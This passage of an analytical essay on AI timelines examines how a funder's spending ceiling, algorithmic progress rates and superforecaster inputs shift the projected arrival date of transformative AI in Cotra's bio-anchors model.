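The commenter who preferred a ceiling based on gross world product equated the two or three extra doublings of spending it allows with four to six years. That is roughly how long spending takes to rise from the old ceiling to the new one, and it is easy to confuse with the change in the arrival date.

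In the table, the state reaches its ceiling in mid-2042, and the consortium reaches one four times as high 4.4 years later. The consortium takes slightly more than four years because the ceiling rises in the meantime. It can then buy four times as much computation as the state. But chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep getting better, so the state reaches the same effective compute 2.1 years after the consortium does. If the consortium's ceiling were eight times as high as the state's, the lag would be 3.2 years.

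A higher ceiling makes the binding date later but the arrival date earlier. Adding four to six years to the forecast because world product is larger would therefore make the arrival date later when it should be earlier.

### A gradual slowdown

The rule assumes that spending grows at full speed until it hits the ceiling, where growth slows abruptly. This simplifies the logistic curve that *Transformative AI and Compute* describes, which flattens gradually.

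A simple way to soften the bend is

spending = unlimited path × ceiling ÷ (unlimited path + ceiling).

When the unlimited path equals the ceiling, actual spending is only half the ceiling. Spending therefore starts to fall below the unlimited path earlier than under the sharp rule, which delays the arrival date somewhat for the richer funder too.

Under the gradual curve with the 2020 inputs, the company with a 0.1% ceiling reaches the early requirement about nine months after the state, instead of three weeks. For the middle requirement, the delay falls from 3.5 years to 2.9 because the state's spending growth is also slowing by then. For the late requirement, the delay is still 3.5 years because both funders reached their ceilings long before. The gradual curve therefore spreads the delay across more cases but does not increase the maximum.

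### If prices or algorithms stop improving

A more serious problem is that the other two trends, falling compute prices and improving algorithms, may also stop. In Cotra's forecast, prices level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude, and algorithmic gains stop after reducing the compute required by one to five, depending on the anchor. A funder that has reached its spending ceiling relies on these trends to make up the remaining shortfall in compute, so its delay grows as they slow.

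| What still improves after both ceilings bind | Doublings per year | Delay for a tenfold lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, algorithms and GDP | 0.94 | 3.5 years |
| Algorithms and GDP | 0.54 | 6.1 years |
| Prices and GDP | 0.44 | 7.5 years |
| GDP only | 0.04 | 78 years |

A limit on algorithmic progress matters even for the middle requirement. If algorithms improved at Cotra's rate but could improve only a thousandfold after 2025, they would reach that limit at the end of 2044. The state could afford the run a year earlier, so its date would not change. The company with a 0.1% ceiling still could not afford it at the end of 2044, and its date would move from 2047 to 2050, more than six years after the state's.

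In the last row of the table, the choice of funder would determine whether the run happens this century. That case is extreme, but it shows that the size of the budget matters most when nothing else is improving.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* comes close to this situation by leaving out algorithmic progress. It argues that AI developers should be about as efficient as nature once they have as much computation as nature used, so also crediting them with better algorithms would count the same improvement twice. It considers maximum spending of $1 billion and $100 billion. With prices and growth together increasing affordable computation 1.35-fold a year, this hundredfold difference moves the arrival date by about 15 years. At recent rates, with algorithmic progress included, it would move the date by just over three years.

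### Recent growth rates

At recent rates, spending on the largest run grows about 2.5-fold a year, algorithms improve about threefold and price-performance improves about 1.3-fold. In doublings per year, *s* is now 1.32, *a* is 1.58 and *p* is 0.38. With GDP growth unchanged, effective compute grows by 2.0 doublings a year once spending reaches its ceiling.

A tenfold lower ceiling then delays arrival by at most about 1.7 years (3.3 ÷ 2.0), and a fourfold lower one delays it by one year. The next table keeps Cotra's starting values for 2025 and changes only the growth rates.

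| Funder and ceiling | Ceiling binds | Early: 10³¹ FLOP | Middle: 2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | Late: 10³⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 0.1% of GDP | 2028.7 | 2029.9 | 2035.5 | 2041.5 |
| Company, 0.3% | 2029.9 | 2029.4 | 2034.7 | 2040.7 |
| State, 1% | 2031.3 | 2029.4 | 2033.8 | 2039.9 |
| Consortium, 4% | 2032.8 | 2029.4 | 2032.8 | 2038.9 |

Faster algorithmic progress makes the funder matter less because a lower spending ceiling leaves a fixed shortfall, which faster progress closes sooner. A company with a tenth of the state's budget has to make up 3.3 doublings whatever the growth rates are. At Cotra's rates, falling prices, better algorithms and GDP growth together take 3.5 years to do this. At recent rates, algorithms alone add doublings more than 1.5 times as fast as all three combined do at Cotra's rates.

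If spending grows faster, funders reach their ceilings sooner, so the ceilings matter for lower requirements than before. The maximum delay does not change. The company with a 0.1% ceiling now reaches it in 2028 and arrives six months late even for the early requirement. The same average over Cotra's anchors falls from 2.5 years to 1.3.

The funder's effect on the arrival date therefore depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. A 2026 post about large language models (LLMs), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates that look very similar. Epoch AI finds that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate about threefold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

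Gundlach and colleagues study the cost of running models, not training them, at a given level of benchmark performance. They look only at open models, to control for competition, and divide out the fall in hardware prices. A method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train, so their estimate supports the training figure less strongly than the close match suggests.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, gives a much higher estimate. It fits a line to models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The line implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from additional training after the main run.

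| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Maximum delay for a tenfold lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 1.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.7 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.4 years |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 6 to 9 months |

The last row probably exaggerates how quickly a poorer funder could catch up in this case. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the cost of matching a capability that somebody has already reached, and it may come partly from learning from the leader's model. Developers can't do that if no one has trained a transformative model yet. But the row would be a reasonable guide to how soon a company could follow a state that had succeeded.

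### When the funder matters more

The rule treats algorithmic progress as independent of money, which may be wrong in two ways.

Some algorithms work better in larger runs. In the Epoch AI experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew about fourfold when the run became 30 times larger. If that relationship held at every scale, a run with a tenth of the computation would also get about 2.6 times less benefit from the algorithm. The poorer funder would then have to make up 4.7 doublings instead of 3.3, and its maximum delay at recent rates would rise from 1.7 to 2.3 years. This extrapolation is very speculative because the experiments were tiny.

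Researchers also need computation for their experiments. If a limit on budgets halved the rate of algorithmic progress, measured in doublings, the delay from a tenfold difference in spending would be 2.7 years. Progress would slow this much only if all the leading developers faced the limit, because a capped company can still use methods that others discover.

A funder can also depart from the common spending path. In the 2020 forecast, spending in 2030 is only $5.7 billion, although a state could afford $304 billion at the 1% ceiling. A government that spent the full amount that year and kept spending at the ceiling could afford the early requirement at the start of 2032, about three and a half years sooner than on the common path. The ceiling makes no difference in the tables' early column because the tables assume that every funder waits for spending to rise gradually, which a government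 in a race might not do.

Limited supplies of chips and power would constrain such a jump. In the earlier example of a sudden new buyer, the funder got only 55% as many chips as its budget would have bought at the old price. At that ratio, a tenfold budget would buy 5.5 times as much computation, which reduces the maximum advantage from 3.5 to 2.6 years with the 2020 inputs, and from 1.7 to 1.2 years at recent rates. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take around five years to build, though they expect government support to shorten this considerably. At recent rates, a funder that had to wait five years for electricity would lose far more time than it gained from its larger budget.

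### When it matters less

The tables use the same growth rate for company and state ceilings. If a company's ceiling instead grew 29% a year, as Amazon's cash flow recently has, it would overtake the state's in about 2031.

On Cotra's slow spending path, 29% growth would remove the difference between the company and the state, because spending does not reach 0.3% of GDP until 2038, and by then the company could afford the state's ceiling. On the recent path, spending passes 0.3% of GDP at the end of 2029, so the company might fall behind for a year or so before its budget caught up. Growth of 29% is a strong assumption, but any growth faster than GDP would make the delays in the tables too long.

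### The forecasting tournament

Superforecasters' inputs from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament moved the median date in Cotra's model much further, by about 40 years. Readers could easily take this as evidence that the funder matters far more than the delay rule implies.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October with the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and gave a range of percentiles for each question. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions that Hadshar used. One was about how much would be spent on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The other two were about the price of computation and the efficiency of training an image classifier.

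None of these questions was written for Cotra's model, so Hadshar had to infer growth rates from the answers. The median spending forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling every 8.4 years, against 2.5 for Cotra. (The template has 2 years, but using 2.5 would leave the maximum delay between funders unchanged.)

| Inputs to Cotra's model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
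| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows combine the ends of the forecasters' ranges for all three questions. Even the aggressive row gives a later date than Cotra's inputs do.

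Hadshar changed five inputs at once: the starting cost, the growth of spending, the starting price of computation, its rate of decline and the pace of algorithmic progress. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the ceiling, which stayed at 1% of GDP and did not affect the median result. If spending starts at $35 million in 2025 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $7.5 billion in 2090 and would not reach 1% of GDP until late in the 22nd century. On that path, replacing the state with a single company would not move the date.

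For the middle requirement, the 2020 inputs give a date of late 2043 if algorithmic gains are limited to a thousandfold, which is within the range Cotra allowed. Replacing only the starting cost and spending growth with the superforecasters' values moves the date to about 2065, and replacing the other inputs as well moves it to about 2080. As a rough estimate, spending accounts for a little over half of the delay in this example, and nearly half of spending's contribution comes from the $35 million starting cost.

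Slower spending growth can delay the arrival date by decades because the shortfall grows every year. Spending that doubles every 8.4 years instead of every two falls another 0.38 doublings behind each year, or about 7.6 doublings over 20 years, before counting the lower starting cost. By contrast, two funders with different ceilings stay the same number of doublings apart. Doubt that anyone will keep raising budgets is therefore a much stronger reason to forecast a late date than the expectation that a company will pay instead of a government.

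The 2090 date also differs from the superforecasters' own views. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year, a lower bar than Cotra's. Hadshar thinks they probably would not have accepted the model's other assumptions, especially its distribution of compute requirements. Hadshar notes that if those requirements are low enough, even the superforecasters' slow spending path is consistent with transformative AI arriving very soon.
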